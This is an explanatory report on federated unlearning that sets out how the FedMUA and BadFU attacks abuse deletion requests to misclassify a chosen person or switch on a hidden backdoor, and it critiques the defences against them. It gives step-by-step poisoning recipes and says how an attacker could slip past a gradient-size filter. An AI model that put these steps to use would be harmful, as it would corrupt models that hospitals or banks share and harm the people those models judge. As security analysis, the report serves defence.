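# Malicious clients and servers in federated unlearning: attacks and defences

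## How federated unlearning works and whom it has to trust

Federated unlearning removes a participant's influence from a machine-learning model that several parties trained together without pooling their data. It builds on federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues developed at Google for training on phones (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016). In federated learning, a central server sends a shared global model to the participants, known as clients. Each client keeps its data, trains the model locally and sends back its changes, which the server combines. Google's keyboard uses federated learning to predict the next word, and cancer centres in the United States use it too, according to *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025).

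When a client leaves, its influence stays in the model. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) found in experiments for their survey, *Federated Unlearning*, that global models do markedly better on data from clients they trained with, and that this advantage fades very slowly after a client stops taking part. So a client that wants its data's influence removed has to request that as well as leave.

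The legal basis for an unlearning request is Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay, for instance when they withdraw their consent. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the exceptions, such as legal obligations and the defence of legal claims. Article 17 refers to personal data and not to trained models, so applying it to a model's parameters is an interpretation made in the unlearning literature.

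If some clients turn out to have trained on corrupt data, the server's operator may also want to remove their contributions from the model without discarding everyone else's.

### One round of training

McMahan and colleagues named their algorithm Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. It runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each of them trains that model on its own data for a few passes and returns the result. The server then moves the global model by a weighted average of the changes:

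new global model = old global model + Σ (n_k / n) × u_k

Here u_k is client k's update, the model it sent back minus the model it received. Client k trained on n_k examples, and n is the total for the round, so a client with 600 of 6,000 examples has a weight of one tenth. The server never sees the examples, so it has to trust the client to report both n_k and u_k correctly.

The 2016 paper acknowledges that clients still have to place some trust in the server, and it leaves corrupted updates out of scope.

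Clients' data are usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that they differ from client to client. A children's hospital and a cancer clinic, for example, hold data on different kinds of patients. McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case with MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, by dividing the training images among 100 clients so that most held only two of the ten digits. FedAvg still reached 99% accuracy, but it took 229 rounds, compared with 20 under the same settings when every client held a random mix. Non-IID data also make removal harder, because a client with rare data may be the only source of something the model has learned.

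### What the server has to remove, and how anyone would know

A deletion request can cover a single sample (one photograph, one patient record), a whole class (every image with a given label) or everything a client ever contributed. The survey *SoK* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) adds the removal of a feature, such as the traces that one hospital's scanner leaves in its images. These levels overlap. If one client holds all the images of a class, removing the class is nearly the same as removing the client.

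No party has everything it would need to carry out unlearning alone. As Jeong and colleagues explain, the departing client has the raw data but can't see other clients' updates. The server sees every client's updates but none of their data. The remaining clients have little beyond their own data and the global model.

Researchers judge every faster method against retraining from scratch without the removed data. Training involves chance, so two retrained models will have different parameters, and the formal definition therefore compares distributions. In Romandini and colleagues' version, an attacker may apply any function to the parameters to try to extract something about the deleted data. Unlearning is exact if that function's output has the same distribution for the unlearned model as for a retrained one. It is approximate if the two distributions differ by less than a small threshold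 ε, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Very few experiments test that definition directly. Papers usually compare the unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's and run a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. In *FedCARE* (2026), for example, individual samples were deleted from CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes). The unlearned model had 82.21% accuracy on the remaining data, against 82.52% for the retrained model, and the membership attack scored 50.38%, about the same as random guessing. This is a good result, but it rules out only the attack that was tested.

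Retraining the model without the data to be forgotten would remove that data's influence, but this is often infeasible in a federation. Retraining takes time and energy, and some of the clients that took part in the original training may have left permanently.

### Why the server cannot just subtract

Recording each client's updates and subtracting the departing client's share is an obvious shortcut, but it fails in the following example.

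Suppose the model is a single number that starts at 0. Clients A and B have data that the value 0 fits best, C has data that 9 fits best, and all three have equally many examples. Each client's update goes halfway from the current global model to the value that best fits its data.

In round one, A and B send 0 and C sends 4.5, so the average moves the model to 1.5. In round two, A and B pull back towards 0 by sending −0.75 each, while C sends 3.75. The average is 0.75, and the model ends at 2.25. C then asks to leave. The server has stored C's two updates, which contributed 1.5 and 1.25 after averaging. Subtracting their total of 2.75 from 2.25 leaves −0.5. Retraining without C gives 0, because A and B would have sent 0 in both rounds.

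The error of −0.5 comes from A's and B's reaction to C. They sent −0.75 in round two only because C had already raised the model to 1.5. The subtraction removes C's contributions but not A's and B's response to them. *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a forward coupling of information: every round starts from a model that already contains the earlier contributions of all clients. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls it "knowledge permeation". The leftover error is easy to see and correct with two rounds and one number, but not with hundreds of rounds and millions of parameters.

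### FedEraser

The 2020 paper presents what it describes as the first efficient method for federated unlearning, FedEraser. It trades storage for time:

1. During training the server keeps the clients' updates, for example from every second round.
2. When a client leaves, the server goes back to the initial model and applies the other clients' stored updates from the first round as they are. The departed client had not yet touched that model, so these updates need no correction.
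3. For each later stored round, the remaining clients take the rebuilt model, train on it briefly and send a fresh update.
4. The server combines each client's old and fresh updates, averages the results by the usual weights, adds them to the model and moves on to the next stored round.

The combination in the last step works like this:

corrected update = length of the stored update × (fresh update / length of the fresh update)

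Each step takes its length from the stored update and its direction from the fresh one. The idea is that C's presence mainly distorted the direction of A's and B's updates, and that a short stretch of training is enough to find the right direction.

The example above can't show this, because A's and B's fresh updates from 0 would be zero, and a zero update has no direction. Raising each client's value by one fixes this, putting A and B at 1 and C at 10, while the model still starts at 0.

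| Final value of the model | A and B at 0, C at 9 | A and B at 1, C at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with C | 2.25 | 3 |
| C's recorded share subtracted | −0.5 | 0 |
| A's and B's stored updates replayed | −0.75 | 0 |
| FedEraser | undefined | 1 |
| Retrained without C | 0 | 0.75 |

In the shifted version, FedEraser applies A's and B's first updates and reaches 0.5. Their stored round-two updates are −0.5 each, because C had pulled the model to 2, but their fresh updates point upwards, towards 1. FedEraser combines the stored length of 0.5 with the fresh direction and arrives at 1. This is 0.25 too high because the stored length is out of date, but it is much closer than subtraction gets.

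The paper's FedAccum baseline replays the stored updates without any correction. On CIFAR-10 its test accuracy was 0.408, compared with 0.562 for FedEraser and a slightly higher figure for retraining. The experiments used 20 simulated clients and four datasets. With half the usual local training and every second round stored, FedEraser should run four times as fast as retraining, and Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups from 3.4 times (census records) to 4.8 times (MNIST). A membership inference attack on the departed client's CIFAR-10 images had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.951 on the original model and 0.629 on the unlearned one, marginally below its score on the retrained model.

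I would not lean too hard on the accuracy figures.

In a separate test in the same paper that varied the number of clients, FedEraser's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 32.4% with five clients and even lower with 25, which is hard to reconcile with 56.2% at 20. Storing fewer rounds, with ten between stored updates, raised the speed-up on the census data to about 12 times. But accuracy on the departed client's records also rose, from 83.8% to 84.4%, and Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the client's influence had survived.

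FedEraser also gives up something that McMahan and colleagues counted as an advantage. They wrote that a server has no reason to store updates after applying them and need not know which client sent each one, but FedEraser's server must store the updates and know who sent them. Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Unlearning Made Practical*, criticise recent methods for often relying on assumptions that are impractical in real deployments.

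Other methods avoid the archive by having the departing client do the unlearning. In a later paper, also titled *Federated Unlearning* (2022), that client reverses its training by changing the model to do worse on its own data, while staying within a fixed distance of a reference model built from the other clients' models. The remaining clients then repair the result in a few ordinary rounds. *FedQUIT* (2024) needs a single round on the departing client's device, in which the client trains the global model to imitate a copy of that model with a lower score for the correct answer. Knot, a system from the University of Toronto, changes the original training instead. It splits the clients into clusters and averages only within each cluster, so one client's influence cannot spread beyond its cluster.

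### Backdoors and robust aggregation

So far C has been an honest client with unusual data, but it could also be an attacker. Poisoning means corrupting a model through harmful training data or harmful updates. The form that is hardest to notice is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a client might add a small white square to its images of handwritten digits, label them all "9" and train on them. The global model then classifies ordinary digits correctly but classifies any digit with the white square as a 9.

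Researchers measure such an attack by its success rate, the share of attacked test inputs that the model gets wrong in the way the attacker wants. If the model classifies 930 out of 1,000 marked images of other digits as nines, the rate is 93%. Researchers can also use this rate to test unlearning, since removing the attacker's contribution should lower it to what a retrained model would show.

A server can also try to stop the attacker during training by replacing the plain average with a robust aggregation rule. The median takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours. In round one of the example, the updates were 0, 0 and 4.5. All three rules return 0, so C never moves the model. NVIDIA recommends this kind of aggregation in its security overview for FLARE, its federated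 learning software.

The rule treats C the same way whether it is an attacker or a hospital with rare patients, and with non-IID data a server will have many honest outliers. These rules also complicate removal. Under a plain average, the server can at least look up C's share, but a median is not a sum of contributions, so there is no share to subtract.

### Three points of trust

Every removal method requires the server or the clients to rely on something they cannot observe directly. Most published attacks exploit one of three such points of trust.

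The server has to trust the content of a deletion request. A client asks it to forget certain samples, which nobody else in the federation can inspect. The server cannot tell whether the client trained on them, whether it has altered them since, or why it wants them removed. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, warn of clients that request deletion to weaken the model, for instance by withdrawing data from a class the model needs. Such a request may look legitimate, and refusing requests on suspicion would also mean refusing people who are exercising a legal right.

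Unlearning also depends on the updates that clients send during removal. In FedEraser these come from the clients that stay. Suppose that B, in the shifted example, is an accomplice of C and sends a fresh update of −0.01 when the honest value is +0.25. The formula keeps only the direction of the fresh update and takes the length from the stored one, so B's corrected update becomes −0.5. This cancels A's +0.5, and the model stays at 0.5 instead of moving to 1. The stored length limits how far B can push the model, but B chooses the direction freely, and if B was already lying during the original training, it chose the length as well. FedRecover, which repairs models after poisoning by malicious clients, relies on the remaining clients in a similar way. FedQUIT relies on the departing client, because all the forgetting comes from that client's single update.

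Last, the departing client has to trust the server's word that removal took place. The client gets a message and perhaps a new model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could save itself the work by only appearing to unlearn, or by making up the measurements it reports. The client cannot easily check by testing the model on its own data. In *Federated Unlearning in the Wild*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one of nine clients delete its images of the digit zero and retrain, while the others kept their existing models. Accuracy on that client's zeros went from 98.95% to 97.90%. Huang and colleagues count this as a failure to forget, but the other clients still held zeros, so a model retrained from scratch without this client's zeros would presumably still recognise them. When other clients hold similar data, a client should therefore expect high accuracy on its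 deleted data whether or not the server is honest.

Jeong and colleagues note that if every participant receives the model from before the removal and the model from after it, a curious client may be able to infer from the two what another client deleted. The attacker can do this while following the protocol exactly, so the departing client has to trust everyone who receives the models.

### State of deployment

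Federated learning is in daily use, but web searches, including one aimed specifically at FLARE, found no deployed system that offers federated unlearning. The public implementations are research code, such as the Knot example in the documentation of Plato, a framework for federated learning research.

The evidence on attacks and defences comes from simulations, in which one research group plays the server and all the clients, usually on small public datasets. These simulations tend to be easy tests of the methods. Huang and colleagues list 15 unlearning methods published between 2021 and 2024, all tested on either IID data or a single dataset split up artificially. When they gave clients different datasets (MNIST, photographed house numbers and scanned postal digits), a method that switches off the neurons most active for a class erased the digit zero for all nine clients, including those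 that had not requested it, and overall accuracy dropped from 94.09% to 87.16%. *FedCARE* omits its IID results for client removal on the grounds that overlapping data make them look too good.

An attack success rate from such a set-up is specific to that number of clients, that split of the data and that share of attackers. It shows that an attack can work, but nobody has yet measured how often it would work against a bank or a hospital network.

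## Altered deletion requests that turn the model against one person (FedMUA)

A server has to take the contents of a deletion request on trust, and an attack called FedMUA exploits that trust to change the model's answer about one chosen person. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) imagine competing banks that train a credit-rating model together. One bank wants a rival's customer to get a low rating instead of a high one. It can't touch the rival's data, and it takes part in the original training honestly. Afterwards it alters a few of its own records and asks the server to unlearn them, with the alterations chosen so that the unlearning also makes the model misjudge that customer.

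The attacker also wants to leave everyone else's ratings unchanged, because a general fall in accuracy would prompt the other banks to look for a cause. It therefore uses very few records and has to choose them carefully.

### Finding the records that help the target

The attacker begins by working out which of its own records do most to help the model classify the target correctly. It could delete each record in turn and retrain, but a bank with thousands of records would have to retrain thousands of times. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, give an estimate without any retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The estimate shows how the model's error on the target would change if a training record z counted slightly more:

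influence of z on the target = −∇L(target)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is about a record. ∇L is the gradient of the loss, a list showing how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters rose a little. The factors are easiest to read from the right:

- ∇L(z) gives the strength and direction of z's pull on the model. A record that the model already fits well has a gradient near zero and so has little influence.
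- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how steeply the average loss over the training data curves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If a change in the parameters would greatly raise the loss on the other records, z can't move the model far that way.
- ∇L(target)ᵀ converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the target's loss. Movement that makes no difference to the target counts for nothing.

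The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient. A negative result means that giving z more weight lowers the target's loss, so z helps the target.

For example, a model might be a single number trained on three records with the values 0, 0 and 9, where the loss is half the squared distance between the model and the record. The best fit is 3, and H is 1. If the target's value is 4, its gradient is 3 − 4 = −1. The gradient of the record at 9 is 3 − 9 = −6, so that record's influence is −(−1) × 1 × (−6) = −6. It helps the target because it pulls the model up towards 4. Each record at 0 has a gradient of 3 and an influence of +3, so it hurts the target, and an attacker with these three records would pick the 9.

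The same method also predicts where the model would end up without a record. For the 9 it predicts a fall from 3 to 1, but retraining on the two zeros gives 0. The estimate is off because it extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in weight, while deleting the 9 removes a third of the data. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that the approximation can be inaccurate when a whole group of records is removed at once, as happens in FedMUA. The attacker can tolerate some error because it only needs to rank its records well, not estimate their exact influence.

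The data used in the formula is a bigger reason for doubt. Koh and Liang assume a smooth loss with a single minimum, and a model that has reached it. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, though Koh and Liang found the estimates still informative there. Chen and colleagues compute both the best-fitting model and the Hessian from the attacker's own records, so the calculation leaves out the other banks' customers, whose records also limit how far the model shifts. The ranking should therefore get worse as the other clients grow in number or hold different data, and the attack does weaken in both cases.

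The attacker chooses records with the same label from those with the most negative influence, because records with different labels would push the model in different directions and partly cancel each other out. Finding 100 such records on one graphics card took 16 seconds for shopping data and 63 seconds for CIFAR-10.

### Altering the request

According to Chen and colleagues, deleting the chosen records unaltered does not work, partly because the server has averaged the attacker's data with everyone else's. So the attacker subtracts a perturbation δ from the features of each record x, giving an altered record x′ = x − δ that lies close to the target. The length of δ is at most ε. A larger ε gives a stronger attack but risks more damage to other people's predictions.

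Unlearning an altered record can remove more than the model learned from the original. Suppose a credit score is a weighted sum of two features, steady income and a long repayment history, and that training on a well-rated record adds its features to the weights. The attacker's record is (1, 0) and the target's is (0.6, 0.8). Training on the attacker's record raised the target's score by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and an honest deletion would lower it by the same amount. If the attacker instead asks to delete a record with the features (0.6, 0.8), the server subtracts those from the weights and the target's score falls by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The extra 0.4 comes out of what the model learned from other banks' customers. Moving the attacker's record only 60% of the way to the target's, to (0.76, 0.48), lowers the target's score by 0.84.

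The main results all use the largest limit ε in the experiments, which is the full distance between the attacker's record and the target. With this limit, the altered record can be a copy of the target's features. When Chen and colleagues cut the limit to 60% of the distance, the attack's success rate with FedEraser and plain averaging fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on shopping data, from 0.85 to 0.65 on MNIST and from 0.95 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10.

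The paper's account of the mechanism is not entirely consistent. The introduction describes the same mechanism as the example, in which the model forgets too much. But the method section treats δ as the thing to be forgotten. The client removes δ from its records and updates its local model. The section attributes the changed prediction to the altered records, which are now close to the target but have a different label. On that reading, the altered records stay in the training data and the model learns a bad example instead of losing a good one, which would be ordinary data poisoning disguised as a deletion request. The difference matters for defence because proof that the deleted record was once in the training set would stop an attacker who invents the record, but not one who deletes part of a genuine record and leaves a harmful remainder.

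In either case the attacker does the local work itself and sends the server an update. Chen and colleagues altered features rather than labels because a server could easily notice changed labels, but a server that receives only an update would see neither the features nor the labels.

### What the simulations found

Chen and colleagues simulated the whole federation on one workstation and attacked the unlearning systems FedEraser and Knot. FedEraser had 20 clients, ten of which trained in each round, and Knot had ten clients. Knot averages only within clusters of clients, so a deletion request makes only one cluster retrain while the others continue without waiting.

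Each system had two malicious clients, and each of them requested the deletion of 0.3% of its data, which is seven or eight images if 20 clients share CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images equally. Each system ran with the plain average, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum as aggregation rules. The main datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of 197,324 shoppers' records in two classes. The rates below are means over both systems and all four rules, and count any wrong answer about the target as a success.

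| Dataset | Wrong after unlearning without the attack (IID data) | Attack success, IID data | Attack success, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.80 | not reported |
| Credit Score | 0.01 | 0.55 | not reported |

Unlearning without the attack rarely changed the model's prediction for a target, so the attack accounts for nearly all of these errors. Global accuracy barely changed, with the largest mean drop, from 82.29% to 81.50%, on CIFAR-10 with IID data. A server that monitored only overall accuracy would see little sign of the attack.

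Robust aggregation gave almost no protection. With IID data, no rule brought the success rate on the three main datasets below 0.75. Chen and colleagues say they averaged over 40 randomly chosen targets, yet every rate they list for an individual setting is a multiple of 0.05, which is what 20 targets would produce. With either number, a gap of five points between two rules is a difference of only one or two people, so the rules can't be ranked with much confidence.

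The attack's success depends mostly on which records it alters. When Chen and colleagues altered randomly chosen records in the same way, the success rate was close to zero on MNIST and about 20% on CIFAR-10. Two older attacks designed for centrally trained models did about as badly. FedMUA also succeeds more often when it requests more deletions, with its mean success rate rising from 75% when it requested deletion of 0.1% of the data to 100% when it requested 10%.

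The bank example has the weakest support. On the Credit Score dataset, which has 97,799 records after processing, the attack worked on 55% of targets, and the model classified only 56% of people correctly before any attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the numerical and categorical features, which are harder to manipulate than pixels. They report credit results only for IID data. Real rival banks would have different kinds of customers, so their data would be non-IID, and on Purchase and MNIST, non-IID data cut the success rate by 21 and 35 points. Some of the non-IID models were also poor to begin with, such as Knot's model for Purchase, which was right only about 60% of the time on a two-class problem.

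The attack's success depends heavily on the numbers of attackers and honest clients. With 20 clients, a single attacker succeeded against more than 60% of targets on CIFAR-10 but only about 10% on MNIST, while four attackers reached roughly 80% on average. With two attackers and a growing number of honest clients, success stayed high up to 20 clients and fell sharply by 60, where the attackers made up about 3% of the federation. The set-up lists 20 to 50 clients but the discussion refers to 60, so the largest size tested is uncertain. Success also fell by about 45% on average as the number of simultaneous targets rose from one to nine.

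So the attack looks suited to a small federation, such as a handful of banks or hospitals, in which two participants collude. These results give little reason to expect it to work among thousands of phones.

### What the attacker has to know

Chen and colleagues list the target's identity among the things the attacker knows, but their formulas also require the target's features and correct label. The influence calculation uses the gradient of the target's loss, which depends on both, and the altered records have to move towards the target's features. A rival bank would therefore need the customer's full record, as held by another bank, in the format that the model uses. It might have something close if the customer had once applied for a loan there, but federated learning is meant to keep such records with the client that holds them. The experiments use test samples as targets and always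 give the attacker the full record, never a partial or outdated copy.

Chen and colleagues' description of the attack as "black-box" is also hard to accept. They mean that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the global model, including its architecture and parameters. But the influence formula consists of derivatives with respect to those parameters, and Koh and Liang's efficient version still needs gradients and Hessian-vector products. An attacker who could only query the model and read its outputs could not carry out the attack as written.

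This hardly matters for a client, however, because a malicious bank receives the global model for training and can compute the gradients itself. The label is wrong, but the attack requires no more access to the model than an ordinary participant has.

### Whether anyone checks the deleted data

FedMUA also depends on a server that never checks whether the records in a request were part of the training data. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) criticise the attack for this in *BadFU* and limit their own attacker to deleting samples it trained on.

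The same gap exists outside federated learning. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked centrally trained models by requesting the deletion of images that were never in the training set. They altered each image to do the most damage once the server had unlearned it. The server unlearned by gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the images it should forget, or by one of two variants. Test accuracy dropped to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on the much larger ImageNet. When they could see only the model's loss values and not its parameters, they still pushed accuracy down to 8.5% and 1.3%. Another version of the attack targeted a single class and kept the accuracy drop in the other classes below 10 points, which is closer to FedMUA's aim.

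Huang, Liu and colleagues then looked for a check that would catch such requests. An honest person may hold a recompressed copy of a photo, so the check has to tolerate small differences. They tried four kinds of image fingerprint, a learned measure of similarity and the distance between pixels. All six worked reasonably well against large alterations. When the attacker kept its changes small, the malicious images were closer to the originals than the honest copies were by most of these measures.

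A better procedure was to find the stored training image nearest to the submitted one and unlearn that instead. The attacker can then delete only real training data, but can still choose which images to delete. Unlearning ten carefully selected genuine images raised the error on the remaining data to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal choice.

A federated server can't run any of these checks as described, because it holds no training records to compare with. It could collect fingerprints from the clients before training starts, as the section on cryptographic proof discusses. The tolerance problem might be smaller for bank records than for photographs. Database rows aren't recompressed, so an honest bank can submit exactly the row it trained on, and the server could require an exact match.

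The assumption that nobody checks deletion requests was still in use in September 2026. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) studies a simpler kind of model, for which deletion matches retraining only if the requesting client contributed every deleted record. Its attack assumes a server that does not verify this. Ownership checks would stop invented submissions, but an attacker could still learn something by adding valid data.

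### Filtering out large gradients

Chen and colleagues propose a defence that needs no access to the data. On MNIST, the two attackers' gradients were generally larger than the honest clients' in the early rounds, so the defence uses the interquartile-range method to find unusually large gradients. It multiplies these by a factor λ, for example 0.1 or 0.5, before the server combines the updates.

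The method uses the spread of the middle half of the values. Suppose ten clients send gradients of size 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4, 2.6 and 2.8. The lower quartile, the median of the smaller five, is 1.1, and the upper quartile is 1.4, so the interquartile range is 0.3. In its usual form, the method flags anything more than 1.5 times this range above the upper quartile, which here is anything above 1.85. The last two clients exceed this threshold, and multiplying their gradients by λ = 0.1 shrinks them to 0.26 and 0.28.

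Chen and colleagues describe a stricter rule, in which the server treats any gradient above the upper quartile as malicious. Taken literally, this flags some clients in almost every round, even when nobody is attacking. If the two largest values in the example were 1.5 and 1.6, both from honest clients, the stricter rule would cut both by 90%, while the usual rule would leave them unchanged.

They tested the filter on IID data with two attackers and requests for 0.3% of the data. At λ = 0.1, the mean success rate was 35% on Purchase, 15% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10. Without the filter it had been 91%, 84% and 93%, so the filter prevented more than half of the successful attacks on the first two datasets but only about a third on CIFAR-10. (The paper gives the average reduction as 50% "compared to the scenario when λ = 0.1", which is presumably a slip for λ = 1, the setting that changes nothing.)

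Two existing defences did worse than the new filter. Federated adversarial training teaches the model on deliberately altered examples to make it less sensitive to them, but the attack still succeeded 65% of the time when 90% of the samples were adversarial. FADngs, an anomaly-detection method for federated learning, lowered success by an average of 20%. The new filter is clearly the best of the three, but Chen and colleagues' description of it as "highly resilient" is too strong, because the attack still succeeds more than half the time on CIFAR-10.

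The FedMUA paper does not report how the filter affects honest clients. Its statement that the filter doesn't affect the system's performance refers to computing time, and the defence experiment measures only attack success. Like robust aggregation, the filter may penalise an honest client with unusual data. If that client's gradient is large because of its deletion request, scaling the gradient down to a tenth means that the server only partly carries out a deletion that people may have a legal right to.

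The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all designed to limit extreme updates. If the attackers' gradients stand out enough for the filter's quartile test to find them, it is not obvious why these rules made so little difference, and Chen and colleagues don't explain it.

### An attacker who keeps its gradients small

The filter tests the size of a gradient, which the attacker controls. In the example above, a malicious client that shrinks its gradient from 2.6 to 1.8 passes the usual test, so the filter doesn't reduce it further. This may work better for the attacker than being caught. The filter cuts a caught client's gradient to a tenth, and attackers in that position still succeeded 58% of the time on CIFAR-10. A client that shrinks its own gradient to just under the limit keeps more than a tenth of it, unless it started at more than ten times the limit.

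Having more colluding clients also helps the attackers. If three of the ten clients collude and send 2.6, 2.7 and 2.8, the upper quartile is 2.6, one of the malicious values. The interquartile range grows to 1.5, the threshold rises to 4.85, and the usual test flags nobody. The stricter rule would still flag two of the three.

Chen and colleagues test neither situation. None of their attackers adapt FedMUA to the filter. Attacks on ordinary federated training already adapt to defences by keeping poisoned updates inside the range that the defence accepts, so a determined attacker would probably try the same here.

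A brief literature search found no later paper that tests such an attacker against this filter. Lu and colleagues discuss FedMUA, but they test their own attack against the median, the trimmed mean and a backdoor detector. *FedUP* (2025) considers clients that repeatedly trigger unlearning to keep the model from converging, and it assumes an honest server that can already detect malicious behaviour. Ng and colleagues list three systems that inspect gradients or score anomalies, then filter or down-weight suspicious updates before unlearning. An attacker who stays inconspicuous could therefore be a problem for other defences too.

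## A hidden backdoor that a deletion request switches on (BadFU)

FedMUA needs a server that accepts altered records. BadFU, which Lu and colleagues released as a preprint in August 2025, works even if the server checks that every deleted sample was in the training data. One client trains on two groups of doctored samples, one that installs a backdoor and one that hides it. After training, the client asks the server to delete the second group. Once the server correctly does so, the model has a working backdoor.

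Lu and colleagues give the example of hospitals that train a diagnostic model together. A malicious hospital could add a faint pattern to its own X-rays so that the model always rates them as low-risk. It might do this to attract less attention from insurance auditors or to move high-risk patients to other hospitals. The pattern has little effect while the partners test the model, but it starts working once the hospital withdraws some of its records.

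Earlier attacks such as UBA-Inf used the same method on centrally trained models, where the attacker gives its data to whoever trains the model. In federated learning the attacker keeps its data, so the server never sees either group of samples.

### Backdoor samples and camouflage samples

The attacker needs a trigger and a target label. Suppose the trigger is a small patch in the corner of a photograph and the target label is "aeroplane". The attacker then does the following:

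1. It takes some photographs from every class, adds the patch and labels them all "aeroplane". These are the backdoor samples. A frog with the patch becomes an "aeroplane".
2. It takes other photographs from every class and adds the same patch, but keeps their true labels. These are the camouflage samples. A frog with the patch stays a "frog".
3. It adds both groups to its ordinary data and trains on everything in every round, following the server's instructions.
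4. When training has finished, it asks the server to unlearn the camouflage samples.

The attacker's training loss therefore has three parts:

attacker's loss = loss on clean samples + loss on backdoor samples + loss on camouflage samples

The clean part keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, so that nobody has a reason to look for a fault. The backdoor part teaches the model that the patch means "aeroplane", and the camouflage part teaches it to ignore the patch. In the simplest form of federated training, where each client sends one gradient per round, the doctored samples add this to the global model's change:

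−η × p × (gradient of the backdoor loss + gradient of the camouflage loss)

Here η is the learning rate and p is the attacker's weight in the average. The two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, so their sum is small. Once the camouflage samples are deleted, only the backdoor gradient remains.

A more precise attack might use camouflage samples whose gradients exactly cancel the backdoor gradients. Lu and colleagues rejected this because the client's local model changes every round, so fixed samples can't keep cancelling the gradients exactly. Their attacker needs only the trigger and can prepare the camouflage samples before seeing any model, whereas UBA-Inf must first calculate the influence of the backdoor samples.

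Lu and colleagues assume that most of the attacker's data belong to the target class and that it also has a small set of samples covering all the other classes. Not every client has such data, but a hospital that specialises in the condition it wants the model to over-diagnose would. The attack might work less well for a client with few examples of the target class, and the experiments don't cover that case.

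### Why averaging with other clients hides the backdoor

Camouflage alone usually can't hide a backdoor completely. The patch is easy for a model to recognise, and every backdoor sample has the same label, while the camouflage samples have many different labels. A model that relied only on the patch would therefore do best by predicting "aeroplane". Lu and colleagues argue that federated training hides much of the remaining backdoor effect.

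As a simplified example, let one number stand for the extra score that the patch gives to "aeroplane", and suppose that images with the patch are classified as "aeroplane" once this number exceeds 0.1. In one round, the backdoor samples raise it by 1.0 and the camouflage samples lower it by 0.8, so the attacker's own model ends at 0.2 and its backdoor works. Four honest clients, each with as many examples as the attacker, leave the number at 0 because none of their images has the patch. The average over all five clients is 0.2 / 5 = 0.04, which is too low for the backdoor to work.

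Without the camouflage, the attacker would send 1.0 and the average would be 0.2, which is above the threshold at which the model's answers change. Averaging shrinks the attacker's contribution by the same factor with or without camouflage, but only the camouflaged contribution falls below that threshold. Real training has many rounds, so the small contributions that remain after averaging may build up, and in the experiments the camouflage rarely hides the backdoor completely.

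Lu and colleagues also suggest that non-IID data weakens the link between patch and label. Clients with different data learn different internal features, so the attacker's representation of the patch may not fit well with the other clients' models. This is plausible, but none of their experiments separates it from the effect of averaging. Their results for two kinds of non-IID split don't settle it either. When they replaced the default split with one drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating uneven shares, the patch was better hidden on CIFAR-10 but slightly less well hidden on MNIST.

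### What happened after the deletion

The simulated federation had five clients, one of them malicious. By default, 70% of each client's data came from a few dominant classes. All five clients took part in every round, as banks or hospitals might. Each experiment ran three times with different random seeds.

The attacker put the trigger into 1,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images or 850 of CIFAR-10's 50,000, about 1.7% in both cases. If the five clients held equal shares, the 850 images would be 8.5% of the attacker's own data. Lu and colleagues don't say whether the 850 includes the camouflage samples, which also have the trigger.

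The main trigger was BadNet, a patch of about three by three pixels in the corner of the image. The table gives the attack success rate with this trigger.

| Dataset | Unlearning method | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small two-layer network | Retraining from scratch | 24.1% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, small two-layer network | FedEraser | 24.1% | 90.4% |
| MNIST, small two-layer network | FedU | 24.1% | 60.1% |
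| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Retraining from scratch | 21.6% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FedEraser | 21.6% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SIFU | 14.7% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100, equal numbers of camouflage and backdoor samples | Retraining from scratch | 39.6% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-100, equal numbers of camouflage and backdoor samples | FedEraser | 39.6% | 72.3% |

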